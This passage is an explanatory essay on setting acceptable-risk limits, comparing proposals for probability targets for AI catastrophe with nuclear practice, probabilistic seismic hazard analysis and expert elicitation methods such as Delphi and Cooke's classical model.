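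In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman pointed out that if the managers' figure were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Experience with earlier solid-fuel rockets suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 25, which a builder might reduce to 1 in 100 with great care. NASA had argued that because people were on board, the probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman wondered whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

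NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before the programme ended in 2011 and lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was slightly optimistic but of the right order of magnitude, and the engineers knew the hardware and had less reason to defend the programme.

### The case for and against targets for AI

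Koessler and colleagues know about this problem and still think AI companies should set probability targets. Their main reason is that a target limits the harm itself, whereas a capability trigger may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Targets also make dangers comparable. If a company measures both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most deaths. With separate capability triggers, it may tolerate a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

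Like any criterion set in advance, a probability target makes it harder to excuse a bad estimate afterwards. It also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so a company can replace one with a better or cheaper alternative without waiting for a regulator to rewrite the rules.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. With AI, the relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and society's weak points. Many of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that reliable methods are lacking.

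AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and nobody expects a power company to estimate every harm its customers might do. Koessler and colleagues accept this but think it calls for a narrower target. They would start with single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where the developer serves users directly.

A limit on the estimate also rewards low estimates. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors each estimate one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, without estimating the total. This would make it harder for an assessor to work backwards from a desired total, but it would help less if the company chooses all the assessors.

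Finally, someone has to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions every time they release a model, without saying so. They would prefer that regulators decide, because the public bears the risk.

People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined a discussion of these questions at the AI Action Summit in 2025. According to the OECD's account, some participants argued that AI was too new for nuclear-style limits, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The reply is historically accurate, but early reactor engineers could at least test pumps and valves one at a time.

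### From a target to a capability trigger

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company set a probability target, use it to decide where its capability triggers belong, and then rely mainly on the triggers. The NRC did something similar when it moved from a target for deaths to one for core damage, which engineers could calculate.

The company needs a risk model to connect the two. In the simplest version,

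added risk per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success per attempt

Suppose the target allows an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and every successful attempt causes the catastrophe. The system can then raise terrorists' chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points if they make one attempt a year, or by 1 percentage point if they make one attempt a century. The capability trigger should be set at the level of ability that produces this increase.

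A company might try to measure the increase in a trial where some people work with the AI system and others without it. The last column below gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 1% succeed without the system.

| Attempts | Increase the target allows | People needed in each group |
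|---|---|---|
| One a century | 1 percentage point | 2,300 |
| One a decade | 0.1 percentage points | 160,000 |
| One a year | 0.01 percentage points | 16 million |

Nobody can run the larger trials, and even the smallest would be very expensive if the participants had to do laboratory work. A company would therefore have to set the trigger at some cruder sign of ability and argue that models below it stay within the target.

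The simple formula also leaves out the possibility that an AI system will tempt more people to try. Suppose there is one attempt a year with a 1% chance of success, and a new system doubles the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. The yearly risk rises from about 1% to about 2%, which is a hundred times what the target allows, yet a trial would show no uplift.

These calculations make the guesswork in a capability trigger explicit, though they don't remove it. A developer who says that a small uplift is tolerable must say how many attempts it expects, and an intelligence agency could dispute that number. Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are still too unreliable to determine where a trigger goes, and would treat them as one consideration among several. Under this approach, a company might keep a trigger that its own estimates suggest is too lax,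 if it has good reason to distrust the estimates. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little to check, because a company can miss its target and still follow the procedure.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, took a similar approach to cyberattacks, measuring expected harm in dollars. For each route of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the expected harm without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, give or take several hundred billion. Many of the other inputs are their own judgements.

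Under the paper's central figures, a developer offering a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would have to limit attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. The paper presents these figures as illustrations and says that only an audit could show whether real safeguards achieve such a reduction.

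The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose is more concrete. Developers would need stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using a fixed amount of computing. Mythos Preview managed this in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while no model from before 2026 had managed it. Anterola and colleagues say that this trigger would stand even if the harm figures were revised. Errors in those figures therefore wouldn't affect it, but this also means that they did not really derive the trigger from a limit on harm. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

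### Proposed limits for AI

Most proposals for a specific number concern human extinction or loss of control, where estimates are least reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of highly advanced AI. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a co-author, urged companies to calculate the constant before releasing such systems and put it at 90% himself, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

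The precedent is shaky, and sources disagree about Compton's figure. Engels and colleagues put it below 3 in 100,000, and The Guardian put it below 1 in 3 million. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 3 in a million is the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculated risk supposedly came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later objected that the physics had ruled out ignition altogether, so there was no probability to compare with a limit.

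The Compton constant is an estimate and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a limit in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

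Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's limit for core damage. In a column by Koch, he instead gives 1 in a million for a meltdown, with the same 1 in 100 million for extinction. The step from meltdown to extinction is also arbitrary. ONR's boundary for unacceptable risk from accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Tightening that boundary in proportion to the number of deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion a year for killing 8 billion people, which is far stricter than Russell's limit for extinction.

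Russell's conclusion may not depend much on these details. The same article quotes estimates of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, including 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. It gives no period for them, so they can't be compared exactly with a yearly limit. But even 10% spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which would exceed every limit mentioned here. For anyone who accepts such estimates, it makes no difference whether the limit is 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. The exact number would matter only if there were a credible estimate that was very low. According to NDTV, Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

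*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, does not set a numerical limit. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, each expressed as "X% chance of Y harm", and attaching safeguards to each tier. It suggests, only as an illustration, that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The tiers would be separated by a safety margin that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the harm. Companies could choose their own safeguards as long as these reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

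Caputo and colleagues think this would suit cybersecurity, where attacks are common and small harms will probably come before large ones. They doubt that anyone can yet estimate the severity of a loss of control. In that case, they would sort systems by how much of a harmful scenario has come true, or by capabilities if that fails too.

Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley, also favour estimates of likelihood, but most of their recommendations read like capability triggers. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. Where they illustrate how to make other thresholds more precise, they write "x%" and "y%" instead of figures, so a company could not tell whether it had exceeded them. They understandably set their thresholds low, because reliable estimates are missing, and call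 for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

No major developer appears to have adopted a maximum probability of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance to a framework whose wording matches OpenAI's. That framework specifies the size of a severe harm but not a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

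xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did adopt a number in its risk management framework of August 2025, and called it a risk acceptance criterion. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. An outsider with access to the model could check this, but it measures how well a safeguard works and leaves out how many people would ask or what they could do with the answers. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, a person who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 64%.

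## Seismic hazard analysis: designing for earthquakes rarer than the record

Engineers routinely design nuclear plants for ground shaking that a site should experience only once in 10,000 years on average. Seismometers date from the 1880s, and in many places written accounts add only a few centuries. By the rule of three, 300 years without such shaking would rule out only rates above 1 in 100 a year, so the engineers' figure is a hundred times lower than the local record could support. They calculate it using probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which combines observed rates to estimate the rate of an event nobody has observed.

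### Building a rare event from common ones

Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, introduced probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Seismologists at the time often gave engineers a single number, such as the "maximum credible" intensity at a site. Cornell thought such numbers ill-defined, and engineers could not use them to work out how quickly the risk would fall if a building were made stronger. There is also no true worst case, because one can always plausibly propose a larger earthquake, or stronger shaking from the same one (Baker 2015, *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). The abbreviation MCE, which once stood for "maximum credible earthquake", now stands for "maximum considered earthquake".

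Cornell's alternative was to split the problem into parts that are easier to estimate. In modern notation,

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(A > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

Here A is the peak ground acceleration, usually given as a multiple of g, the acceleration of a falling object. The result, λ(x), is the number of times a year that shaking at the site exceeds x.

The term νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum size, often magnitude 5, at source i. A source may be a known fault or, where nobody has found the faults, a whole region in which analysts assume an earthquake is equally likely anywhere. According to the US Geological Survey's guide *What is earthquake hazard?*, the American national map also uses prehistoric geological evidence, because a short history misses faults that have been quiet lately. If a fault slips 2 millimetres a year on average and each large earthquake moves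 it by 2 metres, it should have one about every 1,000 years, even if nobody has recorded one there.

The distribution of magnitudes, fᵢ(m), usually comes from a law that Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in 1944:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

In the Gutenberg-Richter law, log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm, N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, a reflects how active the region is, and b is typically about 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. In one of Baker's examples, a source produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every 50 years and nothing above magnitude 8. The law implies that the source produces an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more about once in 5,500 years. This estimate rests mostly on counts of small earthquakes.

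The distribution of distances, fᵢ(r), is largely geometry, since Cornell assumed that an earthquake could start anywhere along a fault with equal probability.

The remaining factor, P(A > x | m, r), is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than x. Seismologists estimate it from thousands of recordings made elsewhere, which vary very widely even at similar magnitudes and distances. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 kilometres from the rupture recorded from 0.15 g to more than 1 g on one common measure of shaking.

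Baker works through a site with two faults. One is 10 kilometres away and has a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once a century. The other is 20 kilometres away and has a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once in 500 years. The chance that the shaking exceeds 1 g is about 4.3% for an earthquake on the nearer fault and 15.8% for one on the farther fault, so the yearly rate is

0.01 × 0.043 + 0.002 × 0.158 ≈ 0.00075

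or about once in 1,300 years. Continuing the same calculation to a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year gives shaking of about 1.7 g. No exceptional earthquake is necessary for this. An earthquake that the region has every few centuries is enough, if the waves happen to reach the site with unusual strength.

Cornell acknowledged that there were too few data on the largest earthquakes to confirm the Gutenberg–Richter law or any alternative, and that magnitude might have an unknown upper limit. He also acknowledged that the method assumes the rate of earthquakes stays constant over time.

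### From shaking to collapse

American building maps long showed the shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If earthquakes strike independently of one another at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one exceedance in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Setting P to 0.02 and t to 50 gives λ = −ln(0.98)/50, or about 0.000404 a year. The reciprocal, 2,475 years, is the return period. It is an average, and the formula assumes that a site that experienced such shaking last year is as likely as ever to experience it next year. Cornell knew that this assumption conflicted with the theory that strain has to build up again after a fault breaks, but he did not think the data on large earthquakes clearly ruled the assumption out.

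A building's occupants care about collapse rather than acceleration. Since 2010 the American standard for building loads has therefore aimed, in most places, for a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. To check a design against this target, an engineer multiplies the rate of each level of shaking by the chance that the building would collapse at that level, and adds up the results. With invented figures:

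| Peak shaking | Times a year | Chance of collapse | Collapses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 g | 0.004 | 1% | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 to 1 g | 0.0008 | 10% | 0.00008 |
| Above 1 g | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.00022 a year, or about 1.1% over 50 years, so the design narrowly misses the target. Nearly half the risk comes from shaking above 1 g, where data are scarcest.

The older rule could leave people in different cities with quite different risks. Two cities might have the same 2,475-year shaking, while the 10,000-year shaking was slightly stronger in one and several times stronger in the other. Identical buildings would then be more likely to collapse in the second city. (Nuclear engineers do a similar sum to find how much earthquakes add to the frequency of core damage.)

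### Rival models and the weight of one branch

The integral accounts for chance variation, but analysts also disagree about what to put into it. They represent this epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, which branches wherever there is more than one credible model or value. Each branch's weight is the analyst's degree of belief that it best describes reality. *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tree for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California includes five possible slip rates for the main fault nearby, from 0.6 to 3.1 millimetres a year. Every combination of branches produces its own hazard curve, and some studies have more than a million combinations.

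Analysts usually report the weighted mean. Suppose that three models give different rates for shaking beyond what a plant can withstand:

| Model | Weight | Yearly rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000004 |
| B | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.000025 |
| C | 10% | 1 in 500 | 0.0002 |

The mean is 0.000229, or about 1 in 4,400 a year, and 87% of it comes from the model the analyst thinks least likely. The median is 1 in 20,000, from Model B. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the plant meets it when judged by the median but not when judged by the mean.

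Suppose the analyst lowers Model C's weight to 2% and gives the difference to Model B. The mean falls to about 1 in 14,000 and the plant passes. No experiment can show whether the right weight is 2% or 10%, yet the decision depends on it. Using the median would avoid this sensitivity, but only by ignoring a 1 in 10 chance that the plant is in serious danger. For a catastrophe the mean seems the better choice, so it is important to know how the analyst chose the weights.

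### Livermore, EPRI and the SSHAC procedure

In the 1980s, American regulators learned how much the weights mattered. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might also occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, which had many nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, then each estimated the hazard at plants east of the Rocky Mountains.

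The National Research Council later reported that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher. In many cases the means differed by more than the medians, because Livermore's experts had given wider ranges and an average over several orders of magnitude depends mostly on its largest values. One ground-motion expert had an outsized effect on Livermore's results, particularly at rock sites.

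Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found that the studies had used different minimum magnitudes and ground-motion models, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil conditions. These differences explained why the results disagreed, but not why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how the two teams had elicited their experts' judgements. Once the researchers allowed for that, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

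So the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to reconcile the two studies, instead wrote a procedure for future ones. The procedure, published in 1997 after four years of work, has four levels. At Level 1 a small team reviews the existing evidence, and at Level 2 it also consults outside specialists. Level 3 adds formal workshops. At Level 4 several experts or teams each produce their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidance, a new study for a nuclear plant should use Level 3 or 4.

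The procedure separates two roles that experts easily confuse. A proponent argues for a particular model, often one they developed. An evaluator must weigh all the models, challenge the proponents, and set aside any loyalty to their own theory. The evaluators then build a logic tree to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which is meant to cover what an informed scientific community could reasonably believe, including less popular views.

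Peer reviewers take part throughout, so they can object before the team has spent its budget. The review is complete only when they confirm in a letter that the team considered the relevant evidence without bias and justified its models. Reviewers who work so closely with a team may come to share its assumptions. The National Research Council's panel faced this problem when it reviewed SSHAC itself. The regulator had asked for an "interactive review", but the panel limited its contact with the committee to protect its independence.

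An outsider can check much of this, such as who attended the workshops, which models the team rejected and why, and whether the reviewers signed. The documentation must also be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the calculation. But two teams that follow the same procedure may agree and both be wrong, and the two studies of the 1980s were compared only with each other. The National Academies panel also complained that SSHAC claimed to have learned from several earlier studies but cited only those two.

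### Rocks that have not fallen

As an independent check, geologists have used precariously balanced boulders that strong shaking would topple. If a boulder has stood for thousands of years, the site has probably not had such shaking in that time.

Rood and colleagues studied seven of these rocks near Diablo Canyon. They used measurements and 3D models of each rock to calculate how likely it was to fall at a given strength of shaking. To find out how long the rocks had been so fragile, they measured beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock surfaces exposed to cosmic rays. From this, they estimated that the rocks took their present shape about 21,000 years ago, when neighbouring blocks fell away.

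They then took the plant's logic tree, adapted to the rocks' location, and removed every combination of branches that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving. This cutoff again applies the rule of three, by which 21,000 years without a fall excludes toppling rates above about 1 in 7,000 a year. The mean estimate of the 10,000-year shaking fell by 27%, from 1.02 g to 0.74 g, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%.

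A later study of rocks 15 kilometres from the San Andreas fault, near Los Angeles, had an even larger effect, cutting the estimated 10,000-year shaking by 65%, Cano Bordajandi reports in *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*. If the rocks are a fair guide, the earlier estimate was nearly three times too high. Anna Rood, who led both studies, said a mismatch of this size raised important questions about how well scientists understand earthquakes.

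The rocks may not be a fair guide. In EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults*, the geologist Lisa Grant Ludwig suggests that such rocks may mark places where the ground moves differently. Researchers can also study only the rocks that are still standing, and choosing the most fragile one makes it more likely that they have picked one that survived by luck. Most importantly, a standing rock can only lower a hazard estimate, so it cannot correct one that is already too low. Three of the eleven researchers on the Diablo Canyon study work for the company that owns the plant. That is no reason to doubt their measurements, but it does strengthen the case for seeking evidence that could also raise the estimate.

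The waste in the proposed nuclear store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay dangerous for so long that the hazard analysis had to consider shaking as rare as 1 in 100 million a year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.2 g and 0.9 g, which is a wide but unremarkable range. The standard formula for scatter in ground motion has no upper limit, so the calculated shaking keeps growing as the rate falls. At Baker's site with two faults, it would reach about 7 g at 1 in 100 million a year. Real rock shatters under strong enough waves, which limits the shaking it can carry, and the motions calculated for Yucca Mountain exceeded what seismologists thought the ground there could transmit. Attempts to calculate the physical limit have helped little with ordinary structures because, as Rood and colleagues note, the limit is far above the shaking that most engineers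 design for.

Japan's nuclear plants, by contrast, were designed for too little shaking. In a 2014 ruling that a higher court later overturned, a court in Fukui counted five occasions since 2005 when earthquakes had shaken plants harder than their designers had assumed, at four of the country's fewer than 20 sites. If the design levels had truly been motions expected once in 10,000 years at each site, there would have been an average of about 0.02 such occasions per decade across 20 sites. The designers had relied mainly on chosen scenarios rather than yearly rates, so this is stronger evidence against the scenarios than against probabilistic analysis. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where a 2007 earthquake produced more than twice the design acceleration, the operating reactors still shut down safely because the plant's safety margin made up for a very poor estimate of the hazard.

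### Whether anyone can test a hazard map

In 2010 Japan's official hazard map gave parts of the Tohoku coast less than a 0.1% chance of a certain level of damaging shaking in the next 30 years, which is equivalent to less than once in 30,000 years. Shaking that strong occurred in March 2011. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) examines what went wrong. Government advisers had put a 99% probability on an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off the coast within 30 years. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9 and released about 150 times as much energy. Its tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

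The advisers had assumed that different segments of the offshore fault would not break together, but five did. A theory from 1980 had supported their assumption. In the data then available, magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred only where young sea floor was sinking quickly beneath another plate, and the sea floor off Tohoku is old. But such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, so the pattern came from a short record, and the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had already contradicted it. There was also local evidence, including deposits from a huge tsunami in 869 and stone tablets that warned people not to build below a certain point.

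A logic tree would have helped only if somebody had put a magnitude 9 earthquake on one of its branches. Even a branch with a small weight can dominate the mean, as Model C did, so omitting one can change the result substantially. The SSHAC procedure might have let the geologists who studied the old tsunami argue their case as proponents, but evaluators drawn from a community that mostly believed the 1980 theory might not have given their views much weight.

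Stein and Friedrich (2014) point to surprises besides Tohoku. In Haiti in 2010, the shaking was far stronger than the map predicted, and in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, it was stronger than predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein's co-author Robert Geller had argued that Japan should discard its map and the methods behind it.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the method, confusing records of where earthquakes occurred with calculations of how strongly the ground would shake. There is also a statistical defence of the map. If 1,000 independent sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of extreme shaking each year, one of them should experience it about every ten years. Anyone who looks only at places that have just had a disaster will therefore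 find many that the map had given a low probability, even if the map is right. Stein and colleagues accept that tests using only large earthquakes are biased against the map.

They therefore propose a test that covers every part of a map, including the parts where little happened. For each of N areas, the tester compares the strongest shaking observed since publication, xᵢ, with the map's prediction, pᵢ, and calculates the average squared error:

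E(map) = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)² / N

The tester does the same for a crude rival, such as a map that gives every area the same hazard. The skill score is then

1 − E(map) / E(rival)

A positive score means the detailed map did better. If a map predicts 0.6 g in the south and 0.2 g in the north, and the reverse happens, its average squared error is 0.16. A map that predicted 0.4 g everywhere would have an error of 0.04, so the detailed map scores −3. Stein and colleagues suspect that Japan's map really is doing worse than a uniform one, because a model can fit the details of a short record so closely that it predicts badly.

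The test is imperfect because a hazard map gives probabilities, not a single prediction for each place. A more direct method would be to count the sites that exceed their 2%-in-50-years shaking over 50 years and check whether they make up about 2% of the total. But one large earthquake can shake hundreds of sites at once, so the count from a single region would be weak evidence. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it may take hundreds of years to learn whether a new map is better than an old one. They suggest pooling results from many regions and fixing the test when the map comes out. After the Haiti earthquake, for instance, a new map showed four times the hazard on the fault that had just broken, which shouldn't count as a success for the map.

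Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2016) go further and argue for abandoning the method, which governments and industry have relied on for almost 50 years without objective testing. It is hard to see what would replace it. Stein and colleagues, who also criticize the method, acknowledge that people have to put up buildings and that engineers need some standard. Going back to designing for a "maximum credible" earthquake would hide the uncertainty without reducing it, and in Japan the experts got the credible maximum wrong.

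Seismic hazard analysis can rank sites and show which assumptions matter most, and even Livermore and EPRI largely agreed on those points. In a region with frequent earthquakes, its estimates for the next few decades are reasonably well grounded in observation. Estimates at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year are much less secure, although a balanced rock can occasionally provide a check on them. At 1 in 100 million a year, the estimates depend almost entirely on the formula.

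### How much of this AI developers could borrow

An AI risk model that multiplies the number of attempts per year by their chance of success has the same structure as the hazard integral, with attempts in place of earthquakes. Developers could put rival models on a logic tree and adopt SSHAC's rules with little change, but they would have far more trouble finding evidence for the branches.

Seismologists can count thousands of small earthquakes. AI developers have comparable data on small events only for some harms, mainly cyberattacks and fraud, which is partly why Caputo and colleagues thought likelihood estimates would suit cybersecurity. Nobody has a record of small losses of control from which to estimate the rate of large ones, and none of these harms has an established counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter law. AI scaling laws predict how a model's performance improves with more computing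 power, not how often it causes a disaster. If someone found a law for the frequency of attacks, it might stop holding because attackers adapt to safeguards.

Cornell's assumption of a constant rate is reasonable for plates that have moved at much the same speed for a very long time, but poor for AI, where a new model can change what attackers can do within months. AI also has no geological traces to extend its record, as the rocks near Diablo Canyon do for 21,000 years. If a model has been on sale for a year without a catastrophe, that is evidence only that the rate is below about three a year, and by then its developer has probably replaced it.

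The closest parallel to the shaking from a given earthquake is the chance of harm given an attempt, which developers can study in uplift trials. These trials provide less direct evidence than measurements of real earthquakes, because participants work on harmless substitutes and are not trying to kill anyone. Developers could start a better record by logging blocked attempts and minor incidents in a consistent form and sharing the logs. After some years, they might be able to tell whether small incidents predict larger ones, but the largest would still lie outside the data, which is where Japan's experts went wrong.

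## Expert elicitation as the basis for accepting risk

Seismologists mostly ask experts to weigh models that some data already support. For a catastrophe caused by AI, experts may have to supply most of the numbers. The result then depends heavily on how an organiser questions them and combines their answers, as it did in the dispute between Livermore and EPRI.

### How a panel produces a number

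The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their estimates over further rounds (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Three rounds typically take three to four months. An American risk assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years.

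The organiser of an elicitation first has to find experts who understand both AI and the harm in question, and few people do. SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on AI risk management, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its largest study, and nine took part (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

The experts must also all answer the same question. In an earlier SaferAI pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI system's help. They wanted to know what defences the target had, how long the criminals had, and whether the system could solve a given problem every time or only once. The organisers later discarded the answers of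 two people who had misread the question.

Many specialists rarely use probabilities at work, and people tend to make their ranges for uncertain quantities too narrow. A facilitator should therefore train the specialists on practice questions and show them how often the true answer fell outside their ranges.

A single best guess doesn't show how uncertain an expert is, so facilitators ask for quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below their 5th percentile and a 5% chance that it is above their 95th. SaferAI used IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of Delphi in which experts name the lowest and highest plausible values and then state how confident they are that the truth lies between them. This is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

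Under IDEA, the experts also meet after making their first estimates to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to reach a consensus. In the pilot, one participant lowered their estimate for the easiest problem from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which brought it close to everyone else's. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding in this way, but it can also lead a whole group to the same mistake.

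### One set of judgements, three answers

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe. They answer 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 500,000, 1 in 200,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The organiser could take the arithmetic mean or the median, which is the middle answer. Another option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For n experts, the combined odds are

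O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n)

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O). If the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, the results are:

| Rule | Combined probability | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 200,000 | Half |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 1 in 9,800 | About 10 times |
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 45 | About 2,200 times |

The most worried expert's answer accounts for 91% of the arithmetic mean. If that expert had answered 1 in 5, the arithmetic mean would nearly double and the median would stay the same. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the least worried expert had answered 1 in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 39,000, while the arithmetic mean and the median would hardly change.

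The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and any of them could be right. If the most worried expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, the risk is at least 1 in 50. The geometric mean suits experts who share a theory but misjudge its inputs roughly at random. The median is the hardest for one person to distort, but it ignores how large the minority thinks the danger is. In the example, the answers form two distant clusters, which looks more like rival theories than random error, so the arithmetic mean is probably the safest choice. The organiser cannot confirm this from the five numbers alone, and should choose the rule before seeing them.

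### Cooke's classical model

All three rules give every expert an equal say. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. The model scores experts on calibration and informativeness (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). Experts are calibrated if their ranges contain the truth as often as they expect, and informative if their ranges are narrow.

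In the usual version, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each seed question. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares actually observed over N questions sᵢ. The mismatch is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. (The organiser gets it by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) If K is the informativeness score, the expert's weight is proportional to

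C × K if C is at or above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that, on 20 seed questions, the true values fall in one expert's four intervals 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.62. A second expert gives narrower ranges and gets counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, for a score of about 0.006. To receive the same weight, the second expert would need an informativeness score a hundred times as high. Informativeness scores vary much less than that, so a few experts may end up with nearly all the weight.

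*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. This evidence for the model is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used Cooke's own measure of success and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

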